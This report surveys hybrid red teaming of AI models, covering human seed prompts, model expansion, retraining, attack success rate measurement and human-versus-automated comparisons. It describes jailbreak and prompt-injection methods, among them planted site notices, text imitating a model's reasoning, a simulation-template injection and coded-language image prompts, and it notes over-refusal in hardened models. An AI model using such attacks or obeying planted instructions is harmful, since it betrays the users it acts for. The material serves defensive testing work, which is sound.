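# Hybrid red teaming: human seed prompts, AI expansion and repeated model hardening

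## What hybrid red teaming is

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find its failures before others do. The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". It reached AI through cybersecurity, where red teamers try to get past a computer system's defences. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traced this history in 2025 and noted that the term is less clearly defined in AI than in security. With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, testers typically learn what the model should not do and then try many prompts to make it do that. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the next tester may think of something else.

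Hybrid red teaming divides the work between people and models. People contribute new ideas and judgement, while models generate many variations of those ideas and test them. The developer then uses the failures to train the target model, and the next round of attacks tests the retrained version.

This report discusses two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them, such as a web page the model opened for a user.

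### One harmless attack, from seed to repair

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker some deliberately irrelevant goals, such as getting a model to urge its user to exercise daily. The example here uses that goal, but the rest of it, including the numbers, is invented.

Suppose a company runs an assistant that summarises web pages. The assistant is the target model, which is attacked and later repaired. A tester adds a line to a recipe page, written as a notice from the site's management, requesting that any summary include exercise advice. When a user requests a summary of the recipe, the assistant ends it with a recommendation to go running. The tester's line is now a seed prompt, an attack written by a person and used to generate more attacks.

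A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether the attack succeeded. Here a model can do most of the judging by checking whether the summary urges daily exercise. It will wrongly count a faithful summary as a successful attack when the page's author recommends exercise, so a person reads a sample of the verdicts.

The next step is expansion, in which an attacker model turns seed prompts into many new attacks on the target model. Here it produces 300 versions of the notice, varying the language, the pretended sender and the position on the page. The judge marks 90 as successful. The developer trains the target model on 60 of these, pairing each doctored page with a summary that ignores the planted line. The other 30 are held-out attacks, used only for testing.

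After training, 28 of the 30 held-out attacks fail. This is encouraging, but all 30 derive from one seed, so the team also needs fresh attacks, made against the latest version of the target model. One tester, knowing that the developer trained the model against fake notices, hides the request in a reader's comment instead. This is an adaptive attack, designed or adjusted with knowledge of the current defence. If it works, it becomes a seed for the next round of attack, repair and re-test.

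### What the repair changes

Hardening is any change to the target model or its filters that makes known kinds of attack fail. Safeguards around the model can account for much of the effect. Anthropic tested its browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, with an in-house attacker that combines many known injection techniques. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards added.

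Changing the model itself means more training, and developers have three main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example inputs together with the desired answers and makes those answers more likely.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same input, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, scores each with a number called the reward, and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

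The last two overlap. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some methods first train a separate reward model on people's preferences, while others adjust the language model directly on the preference data.

Each method can make a model refuse harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal, if the model sees only attacks during repair. In the example above, it might decline to write an exercise plan for a user who wants one. The usual remedy is to mix ordinary requests into the training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used preference pairs in which the better answer was a short refusal for a successful attack and a normal reply for a harmless request. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, rewarded their defender for helpful answers to harmless prompts so that it could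 not earn a high reward by refusing everything. Over-refusal can be low in a current model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, on the Claude.ai site, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of single requests that were sensitive in subject but fine to answer, and that it refused none through the programming interface.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Two different quantities go by that name:

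$$\text{ASR per attempt}=\frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

$$\text{ASR per goal within }K\text{ attempts}=\frac{\text{goals with at least one success in }K\text{ attempts}}{\text{all goals}}$$

A goal is what the attacker wants, such as the exercise advice, and an attempt is one try at getting it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests the first quantity, while jailbreak studies usually report the second. OpenAI averages over all attempts in its 2026 work on automated attackers.

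Take ten goals and eight attempts at each, 80 attempts in all, of which eight succeed. The ASR per attempt is 10%. If the eight successes fall on eight different goals, the ASR per goal is 80%. If they all fall on one goal, it is 10%. Should every attempt have the same independent chance $p$ of success, the expected figure is

$$1-(1-p)^K = 1-0.9^8 \approx 57\%.$$

So the same set of attempts can support a reported success rate of 10% or 80%, and a reader needs to know both the unit and the number of tries. The number of tries matters most when $p$ is small. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the attack has not improved.

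Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same thing on a real but old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, released in 2023. They sent it 160 plain requests with no jailbreak and drew 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. Some of the success credited to jailbreak methods may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

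In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining three figures: the share of 26 goals reached on the first attack (ASR@1), the share reached within eight attacks (ASR@8), and the share of all 208 attacks that succeeded.

The choice of judge can change the ASR even more than the count does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the responses of three small open models. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases gave an ASR per goal of 96.0%, while a language model that rated whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help.

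### Why people alone are slow and models alone repeat themselves

Every attack in manual red teaming takes a person's time. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe it as too expensive for some organisations to do at scale and as hard on testers, who must think like adversaries and handle harmful material. They also expect it to become more demanding as models grow more expert, because testers will need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced an attacker model of that name, human exercises produce valuable examples, but far fewer and less varied ones than robustness training requires.

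Manual red teaming is narrow as well as slow, because testers' experience and instructions guide where they look. Anthropic acknowledged in *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) that most of its testing took place in English and typically from the perspective of people in the United States. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods and argue that instructions limit the harms an exercise can surface. Automation does not remove this limit, because a person usually wrote the attacker model's instructions too.

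Attacker models have a different weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says they tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that fail. Beutel and colleagues attribute the outcome to how the attacker is built. A model that is only prompted for attacks writes varied but mostly weak ones, while reinforcement learning makes the attacks effective but leads the attacker to repeat nearly identical ones.

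Tava's experiments show how the narrowing happens. The attacker model writes 16 attacks for each goal, and the judge marks each as a success or a failure. When a goal has both successes and failures, training makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. The reward does not favour novelty. Attacks that resemble earlier successes also succeed 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resemble earlier failures, so each update moves the attacker further towards what has already worked.

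Tava measured the loss of diversity by using numerical representations of the texts to compute how far apart in meaning attacks on the same goal were. After 24 updates, the attackers in three runs kept 61% to 63% of their original spread. Over the same period, their first-attempt success rate against the unrepaired defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so an evaluation that tracked only attack success rate (ASR) would have shown steady improvement.

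Repairing the target model along the way slows this narrowing somewhat. In the follow-up study, an attacker facing a fixed defender retained 50% of its spread after 12 updates, while one whose defender was also learning retained 89%, though both narrowed in the end. The study ran each setup only once, with small models and a single judge, so the exact figures deserve little weight. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same collapse in their own system, and two recent techniques meant to prevent it failed. For now, it seems sensible to assume that an attacker trained only on success will need new ideas from somewhere, and people are the obvious source.

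### Three ways of dividing the work

OpenAI sorts red teaming into manual, automated and mixed methods, and wrote in 2024 that it uses all three. Ahmad and colleagues define manual red teaming as people writing the prompts and assessing the outputs, and automated red teaming as models or templates generating the prompts, sometimes with classifiers grading the results. Mixed methods combine the two, for example when people write a first set of prompts and a model expands it.

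The mixed category is wide. It helps to split it by who has the first idea and by what happens to the failures.

| Workflow | Who proposes | Who multiplies | Who judges | What is changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People write seeds and a model expands them | People, often specialists | Attacker model | A model for the bulk, people for samples and doubtful cases | The test set, then the target model or its filters |
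| 2. A model proposes and people steer and check | Attacker model, within limits people set | Attacker model | People, often after a model has sorted the results | The attacker's directions, then the target model or its filters |
| 3. Attack and hardening alternate | Attacker model, people or both | Attacker model | Usually a model | The target model or its filters in every round, often the attacker model too |

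OpenAI's work on its image generator DALL·E 3 followed the first pattern. Open-ended testing by people exposed gaps, including images suited to misinformation. GPT-4 then wrote more prompts, using the testers' prompts as seeds. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model in front of the image generator refused forbidden requests or rewrote them adequately. Anthropic described a similar process in 2024, in which experts describe a threat, probe the model by hand and gradually standardise their prompts, and a language model then writes "hundreds or thousands of variations". A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) called the human part a "cold-start", needed wherever a field has no earlier data.

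*PersonaTeaming* (2026) follows the second workflow. Users write personas and work with a model that rewrites attack prompts from each persona's point of view. Eleven industry practitioners tried the tool. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 are similar. Policy experts specify a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's side of the conversation.

In the third workflow, as Anthropic described it in 2024, one model acts as the red team and generates attacks likely to produce a given harmful behaviour. Anthropic then fine-tunes a model on the results to resist similar attacks, which is the blue team's part, and can repeat the process to find new kinds of attack. The company presented this partly as a hope and said it wanted to learn how effective such a loop would be. Two years later, OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker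 and a defender train against each other at the same time, and used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI continues human testing alongside GPT-Red.

Real projects combine these types of workflow. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's systems, it found jailbreaks against the company's monitoring both manually and with automated attacks. OpenAI sorted through more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute. It addressed some with engineering fixes to the product and others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further.

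## What people find and what automated attackers find

The case for combining people with attacker models depends on each finding failures the other misses. Three studies, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, compare human and automated attacks directly. People did far better than automated attackers in the 2024 study and far worse in the 2026 one. AI improved a great deal over those two years, but the studies also gave the two sides different numbers of tries, different information about the target model and different tests of success.

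Chouldechova and colleagues liken this problem to a badly designed drug trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, a higher figure for the new drug would not show that it worked better. Similarly, attack success rates can be compared only if people and automated attackers pursue the same goals under the same conditions. Researchers must also define success and combine repeated attempts in the same way for both, and the judge must apply the definition accurately. None of the three studies meets all these requirements, so it matters whether the differences favoured people or automated attackers.

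### Human conversations against automated single messages

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers attack four defences. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which does commercial red teaming. Each defence was a modified version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The testers tried to get the models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

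The testers talked to the model through a chat window, as an ordinary user would, and each had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started afresh. If a reviewer rejected a supposed success, a third tester started afresh. The automated attacks were six published methods, each limited to a single message. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded on the three open defences.

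| Defence | People | Best single automated method | All six automated methods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal activations | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT, which trains the model against disturbances to its activations | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People succeeded on 70.4% of requests against the fourth defence, a closed model named CYGNET. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but they may have given the model different instructions, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures. People therefore exceeded 70% on three of the four defences, including DERTA, which was already weak against the automated methods combined.

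The judging was, if anything, stricter for the human testers. A human jailbreak counted only if the tester, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o all accepted it, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of those the humans had approved. An automated attack needed approval only from GPT-4o and one person. Two of the six automated methods also had better access than the human testers, because they could read the model's weights and activations.

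The budgets are much harder to compare. People had a time limit but could send any number of messages, while the automated methods ran at their default settings. A successful human attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues say human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and they acknowledge that the results might differ at equal cost.

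The biggest difference between the human and automated attacks was the number of turns. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, while the automated methods used only one. The researchers left out the closest automated equivalent, a multi-turn attack called Crescendo, because its code was not yet public. The study is therefore good evidence that defences tested on single messages can fail in conversation, but much weaker evidence that the attacker has to be human. Li and colleagues decline to call human red teaming superior. They released the successful attacks, 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, partly so that others could build automated attackers that hold conversations.

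Another Scale AI team soon reported such attackers. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) had a person jailbreak one model until it would attack other models, then used it to do so. In the first version of the paper, Scale AI reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the attacker, succeeded on 93.0% of goals against GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later reached 97.5%, which Kritz and colleagues describe as matching expert human red teamers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more robust target, the best attacker succeeded on 60.5% of goals. These targets differed from the four defences tested in 2024, so the results do not show whether people would still outperform automated attackers against those defences. They do suggest that the human lead in conversational attacks was already disappearing in 2025, although a person still had to supply the initial jailbreak.

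In 2024, testers of RR reported that the model turned to gibberish whenever certain terms came up. One of them noted that even a question about what doctors do could trigger this once the answer mentioned disease. RR had the lowest human success rate of the four defences, but part of this apparent robustness was a severe form of over-refusal. The testers noticed it while doing something else, and a program that counted successful attacks would have missed it.

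Li and colleagues also gave the testers a version of Llama 3 that had undergone training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge, and asked them to recover answers to 43 questions. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers lifted it and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers recovered 51.2% of the answers, against 25.6% for the six automated methods combined. This was the lowest human score in the study, and the researchers suspect that attackers need specialist knowledge to do better.

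### Scripts against typing

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public practice site run by the security company Dreadnode, between February 2024 and March 2025. The site's 30 language-model challenges typically involve getting a model to reveal a secret. Most ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

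In this study, automation usually means a program that a user wrote or adapted to send many variations, with or without an attacker model. The comparison is therefore between people who used scripts and people who typed their prompts by hand.

The two percentages are success rates per user per challenge, however many attempts each user made, though Mulla and colleagues sometimes call them success rates for attempts. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0, a nearly 60-fold difference. If every attempt had the same independent 1.97% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and a session of 472 almost always. Real attempts are not independent and the challenges varied greatly in difficulty, but the calculation shows that volume alone could produce a larger gap than the one on Crucible.

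The method of sorting sessions makes this worse. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then used these and other labels to train a classifier, and the number of requests was its strongest signal. A visitor who gave up after five messages counted as a manual failure. There were probably many such visitors, since the median user made 18 attempts in all and 41.1% never solved a challenge.

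Users also chose when to automate. Mulla and colleagues point out that few people write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. Manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but users' choices distort these times, so they are not evidence that people are faster at the same task.

However, Crucible had the fairest judging of the three comparisons. Users had to obtain a hidden code that the site could verify, so manual and automated users faced the same test, with no borderline answers. Automated users had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but some of the gaps on individual challenges are based on very few users. On one challenge, where the goal was to make a model run forbidden system commands, 75% of automated users succeeded, compared with 8% of manual users, but only about four users had automated it.

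Two cases from the logs show the difference more clearly than the averages do. One user reframed a request for a secret as a guessing game and got the answer on the twelfth message. In another session, a script made 613 failed attempts to access a protected database table, and few people would have continued that long by hand. The script then succeeded with a variation that slightly misspelled the table name.

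Mulla and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach, but their data do not really test this advice. The 347 cases they counted as automated had an overall success rate of 69.5%, but this figure combines two groups with different rates. The 160 cases that used only automation succeeded 76.9% of the time, while the 187 that mixed automated and manual sessions succeeded 63.1% of the time. The mixed cases may have done worse because users switched methods when they were stuck, so their lower rate is only weak evidence against hybrid work, and it does not support hybrid work either.

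### GPT-Red against contest participants

By July 2026 an attacker model, OpenAI's GPT-Red, had beaten people at prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play and tested it on scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025. In that contest, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Each scenario placed an AI agent partway through a task, such as checking a user's email, and let the participant write one piece of outside content that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it.

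OpenAI took these scenarios, removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did considerably better when it could query GPT-5.1 and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did best. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and humans on 13%.

The human figure cannot mean what it appears to mean, because people collectively beat GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario in their benchmark, and 109 of those attacks had beaten GPT-5.1. With at most nine per scenario, 109 attacks must cover at least 13 scenarios.

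OpenAI's paper calls the measure an average attack success rate, and 13% is most likely the share of individual human attacks that worked. If OpenAI averaged over all 2,679 attacks in the benchmark, about 96% of them came from successes against other models, whereas GPT-Red's attacks were tuned to GPT-5.1. GPT-Red probably still outperforms the human attackers, but by a smaller margin than 84% to 13%.

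Other conditions also differed:

- **Effort.** GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for the last wave and drew fewer attempts than the other models. Participants could move freely between models and scenarios, so the prize did not reward steady work on this one target. OpenAI gave no query budget for either side when it announced the result.
- **Access.** Participants could watch the agent's response and revise before asking for a verdict, so they had feedback too. But the site hid the names of the models. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, although not on these scenarios, and its query tool can return the target's full sequence of actions, the probabilities of its words and the verdicts of judge models.
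- **Judging.** The contest used a program to check the agent's action and a model to check that the reply concealed it. OpenAI ran its own copy of the contest, and its announcement leaves open whether GPT-Red's attacks also had to stay hidden.

The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is cleaner. With the same number of queries, GPT-Red succeeded more often, so its training helped beyond allowing more tries. GPT-5.5 matched the average human attack without any queries, so a current model can probably take over much of the routine work of writing injections for a known scenario.

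OpenAI adds that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The contest gives this caution some support, but it also shows how much human and automated attacks can overlap. One of GPT-Red's most effective discoveries was text that imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model treats a planted instruction as part of its own reasoning. Contest participants used the same type of attack, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

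The result also covers only part of red teaming. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, the areas where people did better than automated attackers in 2024.

### Where each has the advantage

Machines now have the advantage when someone has already set the goal, success is easy to check and each attempt takes few resources. The Crucible challenges and the contest scenarios fit this description well. Persistence helps under those conditions, and a program's six-hundredth attempt can be as thorough as its first. The advantage should shrink when each attempt takes many resources or when a judge cannot reliably recognise success, as with the biological questions, which Li and colleagues had to grade by hand.

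There is no comparable contest for deciding which goals are worth testing. In all three studies, the attackers received their goals. People had written the HarmBench requests and the Crucible challenges, and Dziemian and colleagues designed the 41 contest scenarios with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. In OpenAI's most realistic test, GPT-Red manipulated an AI agent running an office vending machine. Even there, OpenAI supplied the three objectives, such as cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and GPT-Red worked out how to achieve them.

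No success rate supports the claim that people are better at defining harm. The claim rests on examples, such as the tester who noticed the gibberish about doctors, and on the argument that someone has to decide what counts as a failure before a machine can search for one. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues similarly that automation should complement human judgement in assessing success, because red teaming has no standard definition of it. That seems right for now, though a model might also propose harms that people have overlooked, and none of the three studies tried this.

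Local context gives human testers an advantage only if they know that context. Li and colleagues employed only native English speakers from the United States or Canada as testers, and Anthropic acknowledged a similar narrowness in its own testing. The biosecurity test showed the same limit for technical knowledge. A developer that wants testers with local or technical knowledge has to recruit for it, because adding more general testers will not provide it.

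People can also still come up with a rare idea that works across many scenarios and models. In the contest, one participant wrote a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and accounted for 63 of the attacks in the benchmark. Given the first version, an attacker model could have written the other 62 in minutes.

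## First workflow: people write seed prompts and a model expands them

This workflow starts from human ideas like the simulation template from the contest. A team first chooses which harms and attack styles to cover, recruits and instructs writers, collects their seeds and sets some aside for testing. It then uses a model to expand the rest, filters the output, removes near-duplicates and reads a sample by hand. The most serious mistakes tend to happen before expansion, because a model given a narrow set of ideas will produce many variations on them.

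### Planning the grid

A simple plan is a grid with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell gets a target number of seeds, so the team can see what it has left out. But grids grow quickly. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured coverage over 14 categories of harm in eight languages, which makes 112 cells before adding styles of attack. They define each category by a written policy instead of a fixed list of harmful requests. They point out that a developer can train a model to refuse the requests on a list, so a better score may reflect memorisation.

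The grid should also cover harmless requests that look harmful, since the later repair may cause over-refusal. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing framework from Microsoft Research whose default risks include excessive refusal.

Once the first seeds arrive, the grid shows which cells the writers have not covered. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts from a public contest in which people tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures. Participants had used coded language and visually similar objects to obtain sexual and violent images. The researchers marked hate and stereotypes as gaps for both styles and used models to write the missing prompts.

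Gaps can also guide recruitment. *Reality Check* (2025) calls for red teamers with varied backgrounds and relevant expertise, and for members of the public to complement the experts. Generalists struggled with the biosecurity questions in 2024, so filling a cell about dangerous biology probably requires a biologist.

### How instructions steer the search

Feffer and colleagues also measured how much the wording of instructions affects red-teaming results. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers. A model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy), with three levels of detail for each area, from the broad area down to one specific harm. An attacker model then wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried the attacks on five open models.

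Attacks written from instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%).

Describing the risk more specifically sometimes made attacks less successful. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the broad risk area. The rate fell to about 5% when the instructions named a narrower risk, apparently because the attacks then triggered refusals. But for psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across the five targets.

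These figures are weak evidence for advice to human writers. The attackers were models, and people may respond to instructions differently. The examples and definitions also varied only between the five source texts, so some other difference among those texts could explain the apparent effects. The study measured success but not novelty, which matters because people's main contribution is new ideas, and an example that helps them succeed may also encourage them to imitate it.

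Changing the area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. If a team finds few psychological harms, its instructions may therefore be as much the reason as its model. A simple precaution is to give some writers broad instructions and others narrow ones, and to save the instructions with every seed.

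### Collecting seeds and setting some aside

A seed is more useful with a record of what the response should be. Each of the 45 seeds in *AdversaBench* (2026) has a description of the expected behaviour and a reference answer, and the researchers fixed both before any judge saw a response. The descriptions are concrete enough to check, such as "exactly 3 sentences" instead of "a brief summary". The researchers wrote 30 seeds, ran a pilot, and then added 15 aimed at the kinds of failure they had found.

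Teams should keep recording where each prompt came from after expansion. Zhang and colleagues label every test as an unchanged seed, an adaptation of one, a looser expansion or the model's own invention. Without such labels, a team cannot tell later which attacks come from the same idea, which it needs to know to divide them properly between training and testing.

Suppose a team expands 1,000 seeds into 28 prompts each, shuffles all 28,000 and holds out a fifth for testing. Each held-out prompt has 27 siblings from the same seed, and on average about 22 of them are in the training data. The repaired model can pass the test by recognising seeds it has already seen, so passing is weak evidence that it resists new attacks. The team can avoid this by splitting the seeds first and then expanding each group separately.

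For the same reason, the team should remove duplicates before the split, since different people often submit the same prompt. Only 3,748 of the 6,105 prompts collected in the image contest were unique. Keeping each writer's seeds on the same side of the split also helps. A random split of the prompt-injection contest's attacks would almost certainly have put variations of the simulation template on both sides.

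Even a clean split can leave the test too close to the training data. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from their own attack generator, mixed with ordinary instructions. The share of prompts that succeeded (ASR) fell from 70.4% to 0.4% on a separate set from the same generator. On prompts from another method, ReNeLLM, it fell only from 44.6% to 19.4%, and on those from a third, CodeChameleon, it rose slightly from 2.6% to 3.7%. Because training helped much less against other methods, a team should hold out at least one whole attack style or expansion method, as well as some seeds.

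### Imitating a seed and filling a recipe

The easiest way to expand a seed prompt is to show it to a model and ask for more like it. In MART, a 2023 method that alternates attack and repair, the attacker model imitates earlier prompts in roughly this way. People can use this approach without knowing why the seed worked, but it can easily produce paraphrases.

The way a team asks for variations affects how much they repeat each other. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) compares two methods in four models. In one, the model wrote its variations in a single pass. In the other, it worked over several turns and used verbalized sampling, which asks for a range of candidates along with their estimated probabilities. The single-pass variations scored 0.140 higher on average on Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording. The most capable models benefited most from the multi-turn method.

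The attacker model must also comply with requests to write attacks. Diao and colleagues tried several models in this role. Mistral 7B produced 4,512 prompts that passed their quality filter, while Llama 3 8B produced none, probably because of its stronger safety training.

A recipe can replace the seed prompts. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), an early example from Google Research, demonstrated this on an imaginary writing application with users around the world. A language model first listed dangerous activities, regions, and formats such as comedy routines and encyclopedia articles. Developers would normally prune these lists and decide how many prompts to request for each item. The model then received random combinations of these items and wrote a prompt for each. The system stores each combination with its prompt, so a team can count what it has covered without reading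 every prompt.

The demonstration produced 3,269 prompts, and 41.0% of them contained a keyword for a region. The figure was below 3% in each of four older datasets, but their creators had not aimed for global coverage. A fairer comparison is with an earlier automated method that the researchers adapted to the same task. Of its prompts, 21.0% mentioned dangerous activities, compared with 38.4% for AART, and none mentioned a region.

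Random combination did not give even coverage. Five regions accounted for 53.4% of region mentions, and 13 formats appeared in only one prompt each. Radharapu and colleagues skipped human review of the lists for the demonstration, but they call that review critical in real use. People can steer the recipe by editing the lists, but its main weakness as a hybrid method is that it includes no tested attacks to show the model what works.

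### Seed2Harvest

Quaye and colleagues' method, Seed2Harvest, combines a seed prompt with a fixed list of strategies. It is used to find innocent-sounding prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. One example is "Friday prayers", for which a model produced pictures only of Muslims, although other religions also hold services on Fridays.

The 3,748 unique prompts from the contest came with participants' notes on how their attacks worked. The researchers grouped these notes into seven strategies:

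- **Coded language** replaces an explicit term with a euphemism.
- **Double entendre** uses a word with an innocent meaning and a harmful one.
- **Demography** changes the group of people mentioned.
- **Geography** changes the place.
- **Negation** asks for something to be absent, which image generators often ignore.
- **Vagueness** leaves the model to fill in details, often with stereotypes.
- **Visual similarity** names a harmless object that looks like a forbidden one, such as ketchup for blood.

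The contest produced eight times as many prompts in the sexual category as in the hate category. To balance the set, the researchers chose 250 seeds each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, from as many participants as possible. They gave each seed and each strategy to four language models, which each wrote five variations, making 20 candidates per strategy. A clustering program sorted the candidates by meaning into four groups, and the researchers kept one from each group. With seven strategies, this produced 28 new prompts per seed.

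After a contest that had taken months, the expansion took about 12 hours of computing and yielded 27,650 prompts. That was 350 short of the target because the models sometimes refused to work on particularly sensitive seeds. Such losses are small but not random, so a team should check whether they leave gaps in the most serious categories.

Five image generators each made one picture per prompt, and three automatic classifiers judged the results. For comparison, the researchers also ran the human seeds alone, expansions made from a seed without a strategy, and prompts made from a strategy without a seed. The table gives the share of images that each classifier flagged and the variety of places in the prompts.

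| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Distinct places | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human seeds | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 | 5.28 |
| Seed without strategy | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 | 6.34 |
| Strategy without seed | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 | 5.99 |
| Seed and strategy | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 | 7.48 |

Quaye and colleagues describe the expanded set's success rates as comparable to those of the human prompts. The averages across the three classifiers are close, at 26% for the expanded set and 25% for the seeds. But the rate fell by a quarter on NudeNet and by more than a third on Q16, and more than doubled on the Stable Diffusion filter. Q16 is the only one of the three that detects violence and hate as well as sexual content, so its drop is a reason for caution.

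It is also unclear whether the images showed the harm the prompts were meant to expose. The Stable Diffusion filter compares images with a short list of sensitive concepts, nearly all sexual. Yet it flagged 40.7% of images from prompts about bias, slightly more than the 39.6% from prompts about sex. Either the expansion had drifted towards nudity or the filter was often wrong. The figure doesn't measure stereotyping in either case, and a picture like the one for "Friday prayers" could pass all three classifiers.

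The gain in variety is real but smaller than the count of places suggests. The expanded set has nearly 28 times as many prompts as the original, so it has many more chances to mention a new place, and one of the seven strategies consists of changing the place. Entropy is a better guide because it takes account of how evenly the mentions are spread:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to place $i$. A set with entropy $H$ is as varied as one that mentions $2^H$ places equally often. By that measure, the seeds covered about 39 places and the expanded prompts about 178, roughly four and a half times as many. Combining seeds with strategies also gave more variety than using either alone, although the comparison with strategies alone is uneven because that set had only 1,050 prompts.

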